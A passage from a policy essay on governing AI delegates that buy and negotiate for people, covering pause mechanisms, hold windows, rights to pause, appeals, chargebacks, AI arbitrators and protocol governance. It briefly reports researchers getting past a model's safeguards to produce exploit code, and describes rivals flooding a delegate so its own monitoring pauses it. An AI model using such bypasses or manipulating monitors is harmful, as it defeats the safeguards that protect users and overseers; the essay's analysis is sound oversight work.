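These are worst cases, in which the token was new when the order arrived. If orders arrive at random times, the average is half that. Not every commitment is a loss, since some of the purchases may be sensible. A spending budget caps the total however long the token lasts, so a delegate with £10,000 left in its budget can't reach £48,000.

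A delegate that runs all day needs 288 five-minute tokens instead of 24 hourly ones, so 10,000 delegates would request about 33 new tokens a second. If the service that issues them fails, all 10,000 stop within five minutes, even though nobody ordered a pause. Checking the cancellation address before every purchase would cut the £4,000 almost to zero, but every purchase would then depend on that address being available. A sensible compromise is to use short-lived tokens for small purchases and add a live check for large ones.

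If a delegate buys something after a stop order, somebody has to pay for it. Under British payment law, a customer who tells her bank that her card is missing is not liable for later unauthorised payments unless she has acted fraudulently. A similar rule for delegates would make the operator pay for commitments made after a valid stop order. The cost would then fall on the company best placed to reduce it, because the operator chooses how long its tokens stay valid.

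### Holding an action before it takes effect

A pause comes too late for a commitment that the delegate has already made. A hold window prevents some of these cases by putting a delay between the delegate's decision and its taking effect. Suppose a delegate makes a £1,200 booking, 0.5 per cent of such bookings are mistakes, and somebody would catch 60 per cent of the mistakes during the delay. The hold is worth:

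£1,200 × 0.005 × 0.6 = £3.60

The hold is therefore worthwhile only if the delay costs Maria less than £3.60. For example, if another customer might take the van during the delay and a replacement would cost her an extra £100, the chance of losing the van must be below 3.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that a mistaken booking wastes the whole £1,200, so a hold, like any other check, is worth little if Maria can cancel for free.

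Longer holds bring diminishing returns. If people catch 40 per cent of mistakes within an hour and 60 per cent within a day, the first hour is worth £2.40 and the other 23 hours only £1.20. If people receive too many holds to review, approval fatigue reduces both figures.

Hold windows are therefore most useful for actions that are expensive, hard to reverse and unusually likely to be wrong. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is easy to undo, with sending one, executing a trade or deleting a database. If a payment to an unfamiliar company has a 5 per cent chance of being a mistake, the same calculation gives £36 instead of £3.60.

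British banks have had a power of this kind since October 2024, when they were allowed to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank normally has to tell the customer why, and it must cover any interest or charges that result from the delay. Both conditions would suit rules for delegates, because they discourage an operator from holding payments just to be cautious.

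### Who should have the right to pause

Several people may want to stop the same delegate, for different reasons. No law sets out a complete scheme for this, so the table below shows a proposed one, based on existing rules where they offer a useful model. "Platform" means a marketplace, payment company or other service on which delegates deal.

| Who pauses | Grounds | Scope | Time limit | Reasons owed | Liability if wrong |
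|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Any | Her own delegate and its sub-delegates | None | None | Pays for any contract she breaks |
| Operator | Suspected fault, fraud or stolen key | The delegates affected | 24 hours without evidence of a problem | To the principal, immediately | Pays if careless or self-interested |
| Counterparty | Doubt about a request or its authority | Dealings with itself | Until the doubt is resolved | A short reason for refusing | Pays if it breaks a contract |
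| Platform | Danger to users or a breach of published rules | Activity on the platform | 72 hours without independent review | To the principal and operator | Pays if careless or self-interested |
| Regulator | Serious public risk, under a power set out in law | The smallest group that removes the risk | 14 days, renewable | In writing, and public unless secrecy is essential | A court can lift the pause, and award damages for abuse of power |
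| Court | A serious claim and harm that money can't repair | Whatever the order names | Until the next hearing | A reasoned decision | The person who asked for the order pays |

Maria has the widest right to pause the delegate because it acts for her. Under the American *Restatement*, a principal can generally end an agent's authority even if she has promised not to, although she may have to pay damages for breaking the promise. Maria also needs a way to stop the delegate without going through the operator, which may be earning commission on the bookings she wants to prevent. For example, her bank can block the card.

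The operator usually notices a fault first because it can see thousands of delegates at once. The rules for payment cards are a good model for its power to pause a delegate. A British bank's contract may let it block a card on reasonable grounds such as suspected fraud, but the bank normally has to tell the customer why and must restore the card once the reason no longer applies.

A counterparty needs much less power. If the removal firm distrusts Maria's delegate, it can refuse the request and explain why, as Loosemore recommends, but it has no good reason to stop the delegate from buying insurance elsewhere. The firm can report its suspicion to the operator, which has more evidence and can decide whether to go further.

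Platforms are harder to restrain, because a marketplace may sell its own delegates and gain from suspending a competitor's. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Reasons alone won't help a delegate that misses a deadline while suspended, so the table also includes a time limit and liability.

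Courts have long dealt with the same problem. An English court that orders someone to stop an activity before trial normally makes the applicant promise to compensate that person if the order turns out to be wrong. In American federal courts, an emergency order made without hearing the other side lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. The table applies this limit to regulators. Requiring regulators to make the same promise of compensation would be risky, though, because a regulator that had to pay for every honest mistake might wait too long in an emergency.

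If two parties have paused the same delegate, it should stay paused until both agree to restart it. Otherwise one person could press "resume" and undo a pause ordered by a court.

### How people could misuse a pause

If pausing a delegate also cancelled its unfinished deals, users could pause it to escape deals they regretted. Suppose Maria's delegate signs the £950 order in the morning, and a rival firm offers £800 in the afternoon. Maria could pause the delegate to cancel the order, then restart it to take the cheaper offer. If there is a 20 per cent chance that such an offer arrives before the payment settles, being able to do this saves her an average of £30. The first firm would bear the cost, and would soon raise its prices or demand immediate payment.

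Howlett's Terminate order voids unsettled payments and lets the operator restart the delegate, so an operator could use it to back out of a deal. The draft requires a signed record of the reason and the affected transactions, which would at least expose an operator who did this often. A safer rule is that a pause never cancels a signed order. The time of the pause should come from an outside timestamp, so that the operator can't later claim to have paused the delegate before it signed. If the signed order was a mistake, the operator can use whatever right of appeal the deal provides.

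Hold windows have a similar problem. If the firm has to reserve the van for a day while Maria decides, she can look for something cheaper without paying for the hold. The firm could reasonably charge for a long hold, or allow one only when Maria's side suspects a mistake.

A firm can also use a pause to remove a rival. Suppose two firms are bidding for Maria's job, which would earn the winner a profit of £200, and bids close at noon. At 11:50, one firm falsely reports the other's delegate for fraud, and the platform suspends the delegate for an hour. The reporting firm's chance of winning rises from 50 to 100 per cent, which raises its expected profit by £100. If investigators expose half of all false reports, the penalty must exceed £200 to make false reporting unprofitable.

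A cleverer rival could skip the report and flood the other delegate with strange messages until that delegate's own monitoring paused it. Automatic pauses should therefore be short and limited to the suspicious activity, and a person should review them quickly. The platform could also extend the bidding deadline by the length of the pause so that the attacker would gain nothing.

Strict liability for every mistaken pause would go too far. If operators had to pay for each false alarm, they would set their monitoring to trigger less often, and customers would lose more to real faults. It is better to penalise lies, carelessness and conflicts of interest, and to accept that honest people will sometimes stop a delegate that was working properly.

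### What existing rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to provide a stop. Companies that make high-risk AI systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or can halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

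Article 14 would do little for Maria even after those dates. Annex III covers uses such as scoring people's credit and pricing life or health insurance, but not booking a van or insuring household goods. The button is also for the people an organisation assigns to oversee its system, so a customer or counterparty may have no access to it. The phrase "safe state" is still useful for delegates because it requires designers to consider what happens to unfinished work, such as the insurance for Maria's piano.

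The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more specific but not binding. Systems should use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and extra rights should end as soon as the delegate finishes the subtask that needed them. People should be able to interrupt a running task. Designers or operators, never the delegate itself, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies want organisations to use the technology only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks until it matures, which would rule out many of the uses operators now sell.

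Financial markets have the most experience with stopping fast software. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new code on seven of its eight servers and forgot the eighth. A signal meant for the new code activated an old, unused program on that server. The program began sending orders but couldn't detect when they were complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about four million trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

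Knight's staff had no quick way to stop the orders while they looked for the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there too and increased the losses. A switch that blocked all orders leaving the firm would have worked without anyone understanding the fault.

American rules require brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission found Knight Capital's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million in 2013. European rules, in force since 2018, go further. A firm that uses trading algorithms must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange, and exchanges need a similar power over their members' orders. The rules call this "kill functionality". It doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm can't use it to get out of one made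 at a bad price.

Delegates are harder to stop at a single point than trading algorithms. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading algorithm usually belongs to one institution, which runs its own risk controls and reaches the market through brokers or exchanges. A delegate may buy data from one service, analysis from another and execution from a third. The payment company is the closest equivalent to a broker because most costly actions have to pass through it, but it can't stop a delegate from promising to pay later.

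### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models that other companies were building products on. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

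Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time without specific details of the security concern. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

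The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

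As a pause, the order was fast but poorly defined. Rozenshtein explains that the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set out a proper process. An emergency power has to work quickly, but the government could have given Anthropic written reasons and a review date without delaying the order.

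Suppose Maria's delegate had been running on Fable 5 that Friday. Maria lives in Britain, so she would probably have been among the foreigners the order targeted, though she had nothing to do with the dispute. Her delegate would have stopped halfway through its negotiations, as would every other delegate that depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute. The removal firm's delegate would have stopped too if it used the same model. A seven-day mandate like Maria's would have expired long before the model came back.

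Withdrawing a model also leaves the delegate's authority in place. Maria's mandate, the delegate's keys and its payment tokens would have stayed valid, so a thief who had copied them could have kept using them. An operator that loses its model should therefore also pause the affected mandates, unless it can move the delegates to another model immediately.

They could be moved because Anthropic's other models stayed available. But the earlier checks don't cover a replacement, so operators should test one in advance, tell customers when they switch to it, and lower its spending limits at first. An operator without a tested replacement should at least send each customer a list of unfinished tasks and deadlines.

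Anthropic had also added a classifier to Fable 5 by the time it returned. This smaller AI system screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. After the restart, the older model might therefore have done part of the work of a delegate built on Fable 5, so the delegate's operator had good reason to repeat its tests. Operators that used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer, because Anthropic had to restore access there separately.

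A narrower order would have required Anthropic to know each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. Checking nationality would have let American users keep their access, but every operator would have to collect passport details, even from people booking a van.

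Operators still can't predict which models a future order might affect. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the government had not published its new framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which ones it covered. Conner had urged Congress in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, to consider a clear power to restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court. A published end date would help operators decide, on the first evening of a pause, whether to wait for the model or move their customers' delegates to another one.

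## How a delegate's decision can be appealed and undone

Pausing a delegate prevents new mistakes but leaves its past bookings and payments in place. Anyone harmed by one of these needs an appeal, in which someone other than the delegate reviews the decision and can change or undo it. Maria, the removal firm and her neighbour have different evidence and legal rights, so what an appeal can achieve depends on which of them makes it.

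### Who complains and what they must prove

| Who complains | Complaint | What they must prove | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, the principal | Her delegate exceeded or misread its mandate | What she authorised, what the delegate did and what it cost her | Refund or damages from the operator, or cancellation of the deal if the firm knew the delegate lacked authority |
| The removal firm, a counterparty | Maria's side broke a commitment | A signed order, a mandate that covered it and a loss | Payment or damages |
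| The neighbour, an outsider | A deal between other people caused harm | A legal right, the harm and who caused it | Damages, an order to stop, or correction of a false record |

Maria can easily prove that her delegate exceeded a written limit, because anyone can compare the receipt with the mandate. It is harder to prove that the delegate misread her instructions. The £90 policy that excludes her piano satisfies every field of her mandate, so she needs a record of what she told the delegate in ordinary language. British rules let her cancel most insurance policies within 14 days, but that doesn't help if she discovers the exclusion after the movers drop the piano. Her claim is then against the operator, because the insurer relied on a valid mandate.

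Maria also has to object promptly. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an American court might ask whether the customer ratified an unauthorised deal by accepting it afterwards. If Maria learns of an extra charge before the move and lets the crew carry on, the firm can argue that she agreed to it.

The firm usually has the best evidence, because it holds an order signed by Maria's delegate. If she cancels on the morning of the move, the firm has to show what the cancellation cost it, minus anything it earned by sending the van to another customer.

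Suppose Maria's delegate asks the council to suspend a parking bay but gives the wrong date, and the council tows her neighbour's car and issues a fine. The neighbour has the worst evidence of anyone involved, because they have no receipt and may not know that a delegate made the request. The council should therefore keep the name of the delegate's operator with the request and give it to anyone who challenges the fine.

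### An £80 overcharge, stage by stage

Suppose the order that both delegates signed gives a price of £950. On 20 December, the day after the move, the firm takes another £80 from Maria's card for carrying furniture down from the fourth floor. The firm points to a message of 10 December in which its delegate mentioned the charge and hers replied, "That's fine." Neither delegate signed a new order. The dispute could go through these stages:

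1. Maria gets the records from the operator. They show a signature for £950 and none for the £80. Her mandate lapsed on 14 December, so she has to complain herself or sign a new mandate that lets the delegate do it.
2. She sends the records to the firm and asks for her money back. A good protocol would give the firm a deadline, such as five days, and require a person to read any complaint that its delegate wants to reject.
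3. If the two sides agreed in advance to use escrow, she posts a bond and a panel decides.
4. Otherwise she asks her bank for a chargeback, which reclaims the money through the card network. The firm can reply with its own evidence.
5. If the bank refuses to try, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. This is free, but the ombudsman examines whether the bank treated her fairly, and the firm isn't a party to the case.
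6. She can sue the firm in the small claims court. Filing a claim of this size costs about £35, which the firm normally has to repay if she wins.
7. If the court decides that "That's fine" was binding, she can claim the £80 from the operator, whose delegate agreed to a charge she had not approved.

Few people would go through all seven stages for £80, so most of the practical protection has to come from the first four.

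### Putting money behind a challenge

Tomašev and colleagues describe an "optimistic" procedure for stage 3, so called because it assumes that the work was good unless somebody objects:

1. Before starting, the party doing the work puts a stake into escrow.
2. The customer can challenge the result within an agreed period by posting a matching bond. If she doesn't, the result stands.
3. Software tries to settle the challenge, for example by comparing the charge with the signed order.
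4. If that fails, a panel of human experts or AI systems decides.
5. The escrow software then releases the stake or confiscates it, according to the ruling.

Let w be Maria's chance of winning, L the loss she would recover and B the bond she forfeits if she loses. A challenge pays on average if:

wL > (1 − w)B

which simplifies to:

B < wL/(1 − w)

With L = £80 and w = 0.6, an appeal is worthwhile for her only if the bond is below £120. If the order's small print allowed extra charges for difficult access, her chance of winning might fall to 0.3, and the limit would drop to about £34. A £50 bond would therefore discourage the weak claim but not the strong one.

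Whether a challenge is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the "matching" bond. If Maria has to match a £950 stake, a challenge pays only if her chance of winning is above 950/(950 + 80), or about 92 per cent. If she has to match only the £80 in dispute, she needs just over an even chance. The time a challenge takes also lowers the bond she would accept. If it takes an hour that she values at £20, and her chance of winning is w = 0.6, the highest worthwhile bond falls from £120 to £70, so even an £80 bond would put her off.

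The formula also assumes that she can afford to lose. With an £80 bond and a 60 per cent chance of winning, she gains £16 on average but has a 40 per cent chance of losing another £80. Someone with £60 in the bank can't post the bond, however strong the claim. The firm benefits whenever people don't challenge. If one customer in ten challenges an £80 overcharge and always wins, the firm still keeps an average of £72 per customer. Removing that profit would take a penalty of £720 for each successful challenge.

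*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet draft on disputes between delegates, proposes a filing fee of 10 per cent of the transaction. Winners get it back, losers who brought new evidence forfeit half, and losers with a frivolous claim forfeit all of it. On a $950 job the fee would be $95. To break even, someone contesting an $80 overcharge would need a 54 per cent chance of winning if losing meant forfeiting the whole fee, or 37 per cent if it meant forfeiting half. A fee of 10 per cent of the amount in dispute would be $8. Maria couldn't use the scheme, because its first version covers only American businesses.

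The EU's Digital Services Act is more favorable to challengers. When a user takes a platform's decision to an outside dispute body, the platform pays most or all of the fees. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith. It seems better to use this model for consumers like Maria and require bonds only from companies that file challenges in bulk.

### How long the challenge window should stay open

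A challenge window is the period after an action during which someone can contest it. Stone would allow 72 hours for small transactions and 14 days for large ones. Maria would notice an overcharge in that time if she read her bank statement, but might not notice a gap in her insurance for months. Under the optimistic procedure, a mistake found after the window closes affects only the delegate's reputation, which matters little if the firm is about to close down.

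Longer windows tie up money. If capital costs the firm 10 per cent a year, holding a £950 stake costs about £0.78 for three days, £3.64 for 14 days and £31 for 120 days, which customers would pay through higher prices. Releasing most of the stake early and keeping £100 for the full 120 days would cost about £3.30, and the £100 would still cover an £80 overcharge.

The rules also have to cover what happens when a panel misses its deadline. Stone's draft has two conflicting rules for this. Under the rule in its table, the buyer gets the money back. Under the rule recommended in its text, the money stays in escrow and another panel is appointed. The second rule is better, because under the first a dishonest buyer could flood the panel with cases and win by default.

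### Rights that people already have

| Rule | What it offers | Position in December 2026 | Useful for the £80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Human review of some fully automated decisions | In force; Britain has had its own version since February 2026 | No |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | An explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system | Probably little practical effect until 2 December 2027 | No |
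| Colorado's AI law | Correction of wrong data and human review of major decisions | Replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Section 10 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Cancellation of some mistakes made when dealing with software | In force in 49 states | No |
| Card chargeback | A refund through the customer's bank | Available under card networks' rules | Yes |
| Exchange rules on clearly erroneous trades | Cancellation of trades far from the market price | In use on American stock exchanges | No |

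Article 22 covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. An £80 charge is too small to count, but Article 22 would probably apply if a landlord's delegate rejected Maria's application for a flat. If a company automates such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene, though the human can still reach the same decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This could matter in delegation chains, where one company's delegate scores an applicant and another company's delegate acts on the score.

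Article 86 gives people an explanation, which may help them appeal a decision but doesn't reverse it. It depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed. Colorado passed its original law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Like the two European rules, the new version concerns major decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans.

Section 10 looks more promising for ordinary purchases. Suppose an American customer accidentally orders ten vans from a firm's delegate. She can cancel if the delegate gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, provided she tells the firm promptly, returns anything she received and hasn't benefited from it. But the section covers an error made by "the individual", so it fits badly if her own delegate placed the order. A firm can also avoid the rule by asking for confirmation, and a customer's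 delegate may confirm the wrong order without the customer seeing the question.

Stock exchanges have a simpler test for mistakes. A trader can ask for a review, usually within 30 minutes, and the exchange may cancel the trade if the price was too far from the market. Nobody has to prove what the trader or the software intended. The rule also protects the other party to the trade. After Knight Capital's software failure in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent, and Knight bore most of its losses. A protocol for delegates could use a similar test, for example by allowing quick cancellation when a price is less than half the next-lowest quote.

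### Getting the money back

A chargeback is Maria's best chance of recovering the £80 because she has a signed price and the firm took more. ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution*, a guide from a company that sells payment tools for AI systems, says that customers have roughly 120 days from the transaction to file a dispute. The bank provisionally returns the money after 30 to 45 days, and the card network usually decides within 60 to 120 days.

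Chargebacks work less well if the delegate bought the wrong thing. The insurer that sold Maria a policy without piano cover supplied what her delegate ordered, and she had authorised the delegate to buy it. Robylon, another software vendor, points out that card networks wrote their rules for purchases in which a person clicks "buy". According to Robylon, American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by AI systems on its network. That would help some customers, but it is a company policy rather than a legal right. It also gives people a reason to blame their delegate for purchases they regret.

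Version 0.2 of AP2, the payments protocol, explains how to check that a mandate, an order and their receipts belong together, so that they can serve as evidence of what each side saw. It has no procedure for taking back a completed payment (a clawback). It also doesn't cover who resolves a dispute, how long companies must keep the documents or how Maria can obtain them. The specification suggests that an automatic way to retrieve the order would be very useful, but leaves it for later. Until then, Maria's operator should give her a copy of every signed document when the deal is made.

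### How often appeals succeed

The largest body of evidence on appeals against automated decisions comes from social media, where users dispute deleted posts and suspended accounts rather than purchases. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

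These figures show that appeals can correct many mistakes, but they don't measure how often the original decisions were wrong, because people with hopeless cases tend not to appeal and neither do many people with good ones. Winning an appeal also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the outside bodies can't bind the platforms. If Maria's £80 were in escrow, the panel could return it without the firm's cooperation.

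The Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. But 165 million complaints in two years is about 226,000 a day, so a person can't spend long on most of them.

### AI systems as judges

AI could decide the appeals. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes an arbitration design in which the parties agree in advance to use a neutral AI adjudicator and confirm that it has understood their contract. If a dispute arises, the adjudicator collects messages and transaction logs, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable views and explains its decision. Escrow software then moves the money. For a small fee, either side can submit more evidence and have an AI system reconsider the case in greater depth. They can pay a larger fee to bring in human auditors, or go to court as a last resort.

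This would work well for Maria's overcharge, which depends on a few messages and a signed order. It would work much less well for a dispute over a scratched piano, because Forethought acknowledges that current systems lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events. Forethought also thinks nobody can yet guarantee the neutrality that the full version would need. It suggests running an AI adjudicator alongside ordinary arbitration to see where their decisions differ, with only the human decision taking effect.

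The closest existing service is the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, which opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator revises and issues the decision, and the parties never see the AI's draft.

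There is almost no evidence yet of how well the service works. The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* reported one pending case in February 2026, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that the service had issued no decisions by March. The American Arbitration Association cites "early results" as the source for savings of at least 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. But its own leaflet gave much the same figures in October 2025, before the service opened, so they cannot have come from decided cases.

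Price is another obstacle. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) advertises AI arbitration at a flat $10,000, compared with $100,000 for conventional arbitration. That could be a bargain for a large company, but an £80 dispute needs a service that costs a pound or two.

A human signature may add less protection than it seems to. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that people reviewing a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it contains errors. The association could test for this by planting mistakes in some drafts. Gorer also warns that low-value cases may end up with AI while expensive ones get careful human attention.

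Courts may also annul a decision that an arbitrator left to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a Quebec case in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI to assist them but not to let it drive the decision. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court held that a legal error by the arbitrator was not grounds for annulling the award, but that handing over part of the decision was. An award with legal errors can therefore stand if a human made the decision. Annulment took more than eight months. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) dates the award to 8 August 2025 and the annulment to 22 April 2026, after which the parties had to choose a new arbitrator and start again.

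An AI judge may also share a model with the delegate whose decision it reviews. Tomašev and colleagues warn that depending on a few models creates a single point of failure. If Maria's delegate treated "That's fine" as a pleasantry and the firm's delegate treated it as consent, a judge built on the firm's model might side with the firm every time. If both delegates and the judge shared a blind spot, appeals would fail and the low reversal rate would make the delegates look reliable. There is also some evidence of favouritism, as Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own writing above writing by people or other models.

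The parties should therefore know which model the judge uses and be able to demand a different one. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of an article in The Verge, says that the American Arbitration Association's system runs on OpenAI's models, so a firm whose delegate also uses them should disclose that. Changing the model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because different developers train their models on much of the same text. For cases that matter to the loser, the last appeal should go to a person who reads the evidence before seeing the AI's answer.

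### When appeals are slower than the harm

Delegates can file complaints as quickly as they make purchases. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400 per cent after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Suppose an office receives 100 objections a day and can decide 100. If it starts receiving 500 a day, it will have a backlog of 8,000 after 20 working days. Clearing that backlog would take another 80 working days, even if no more objections arrived.

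Stone would let delegates report problems but allow only principals to file disputes. This would reduce the number of disputes, but some people with good claims would be too busy or ill to file them. Sorting the cases may work better, because software can almost instantly settle a dispute over whether a charge matches a signed order. If 80 per cent of the 500 objections were this simple, people would again have only 100 a day to decide.

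It should also be possible to appeal mistakes with the same cause together. If a company's delegate makes 20 wrong purchases a minute, the company has 1,200 to undo after an hour. Appealing them separately, at half an hour each, would take one person about 15 weeks. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades together because they had a record of every trade and a common rule. A marketplace or payment company could do the same for delegates that deal through it. In the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe, where no central authority governs the delegates, a company might have to ask each seller separately to undo its delegate's purchases.

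False information is harder to take back than money. Suppose the removal firm's delegate responds to Maria's chargeback by recording her as a customer who doesn't pay, and a reputation service passes this to 300 firms within a minute. If a person corrects the entry 30 days later, Maria may already have lost several bookings. European and British data protection law lets her ask the firm to restrict its use of the entry while it checks the facts. If the entry was wrong, the firm must also tell those who received it about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

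For delegates, the restriction should be automatic. The service that spread the entry in a minute can mark it "disputed" just as quickly and leave the final decision to a slower human review. Dishonest customers would also dispute true entries, so the mark should expire after a week or two unless the customer provides some evidence.

An appeal can't undo a missed moving day. Suppose the firm's delegate wrongly cancels Maria's van at 6 p.m. on 18 December. Stone's draft gives an AI panel four hours to rule on a small dispute, which might just save the booking if the firm still has a van and crew. A court could award her money months later, but by then she would have had to find another van or stay in the old flat. A cancellation this close to the move should therefore go through a hold window, so she can object before the firm gives her van to someone else.

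## Who writes the rules and who can enforce them

A hold window can save Maria's moving day only if somebody makes the removal firm use one. The engineers who maintain A2A could define a standard message for a cancellation that hasn't taken effect. A marketplace could drop firms whose delegates cancel without warning. A court could award Maria enough damages to make other firms more careful, and Parliament could make the delay compulsory.

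| Source of rules | Who decides | Sanction | Whom it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards bodies | Engineers, many of them employed by member companies | Software that ignores the standard can't connect, or loses a certificate | Customers, small firms and affected outsiders such as Maria's neighbour |
| Platforms and payment networks | The company that owns the service | Fees, suspension or exclusion | Users, and competitors who depend on the service |
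| Courts and regulators applying existing law | Judges and officials, usually after a complaint | Damages, fines and orders to stop | People whose losses are too small to pursue |
| New legislation | Elected politicians, then whichever body enforces the law | Whatever the law provides, including bans | People in other countries |

A marketplace can suspend a firm within a minute, while a court case takes months and a new law often takes years.

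### Who controls the protocols

Large AI companies wrote the main protocols and then handed them to industry bodies. Anthropic released MCP in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. This foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google launched A2A and AP2 in 2025. It gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, and the protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The FIDO Alliance manages AP2.

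No single company now owns these protocols, but companies with money and staff to spare still have the most influence. They pay for seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board, which sets budgets and admits new projects. The projects make their own technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change to MCP, for example, but a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. Maria could join a discussion about how delegates should display spending limits, but she is unlikely to attend.

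Standards bodies can't fine anyone, but they can refuse to certify a product, which matters only if customers ask for the certificate. Otherwise they rely on software to reject badly formed messages, which gives an operator no reason to make its messages honest.

The US government has mostly left this work to industry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no power to regulate companies, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. By that spring, NIST had asked industry how to secure AI agents and published a concept paper on identifying and authorising them and recording what they do. These were consultations, so they set no requirements for operators. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but government buyers can require them in contracts, and a court might treat ignoring them as a sign of carelessness.

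An individual's Internet draft has even less standing. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. Each draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". A proposal normally becomes an Internet standard only after a working group adopts it, the wider community reviews it and a steering group approves it. Howlett's emergency stop and Stone's dispute procedure are individual drafts, so a removal firm that ignores them breaches no standard. They would bind the firm only if it agreed in a contract to follow them.

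### Rules made by platforms and payment networks

Losing access to a payment network hurts an operator far more than losing a certificate. Mastercard announced in 2025 that it would register and verify AI agents before letting them pay through its Agent Pay service. That amounts to a private registry that can reach operators in any country where Mastercard does business. Banks can similarly close the account of a shop that attracts too many chargebacks.

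Platforms can act without first convincing a judge, which helps them stop fraud quickly. But Maria has no vote on their rules, and a suspended operator may have nowhere to appeal.

### May a platform refuse delegates?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* and *Delegation Rights* both hold that a user who is entitled to a service may send a delegate to use it. On this view, if Maria may compare removal firms on a marketplace herself, the marketplace shouldn't turn her away for using software to do it. Otherwise every marketplace could admit only its own delegate, and Maria would have to bargain through a representative chosen by the other side.

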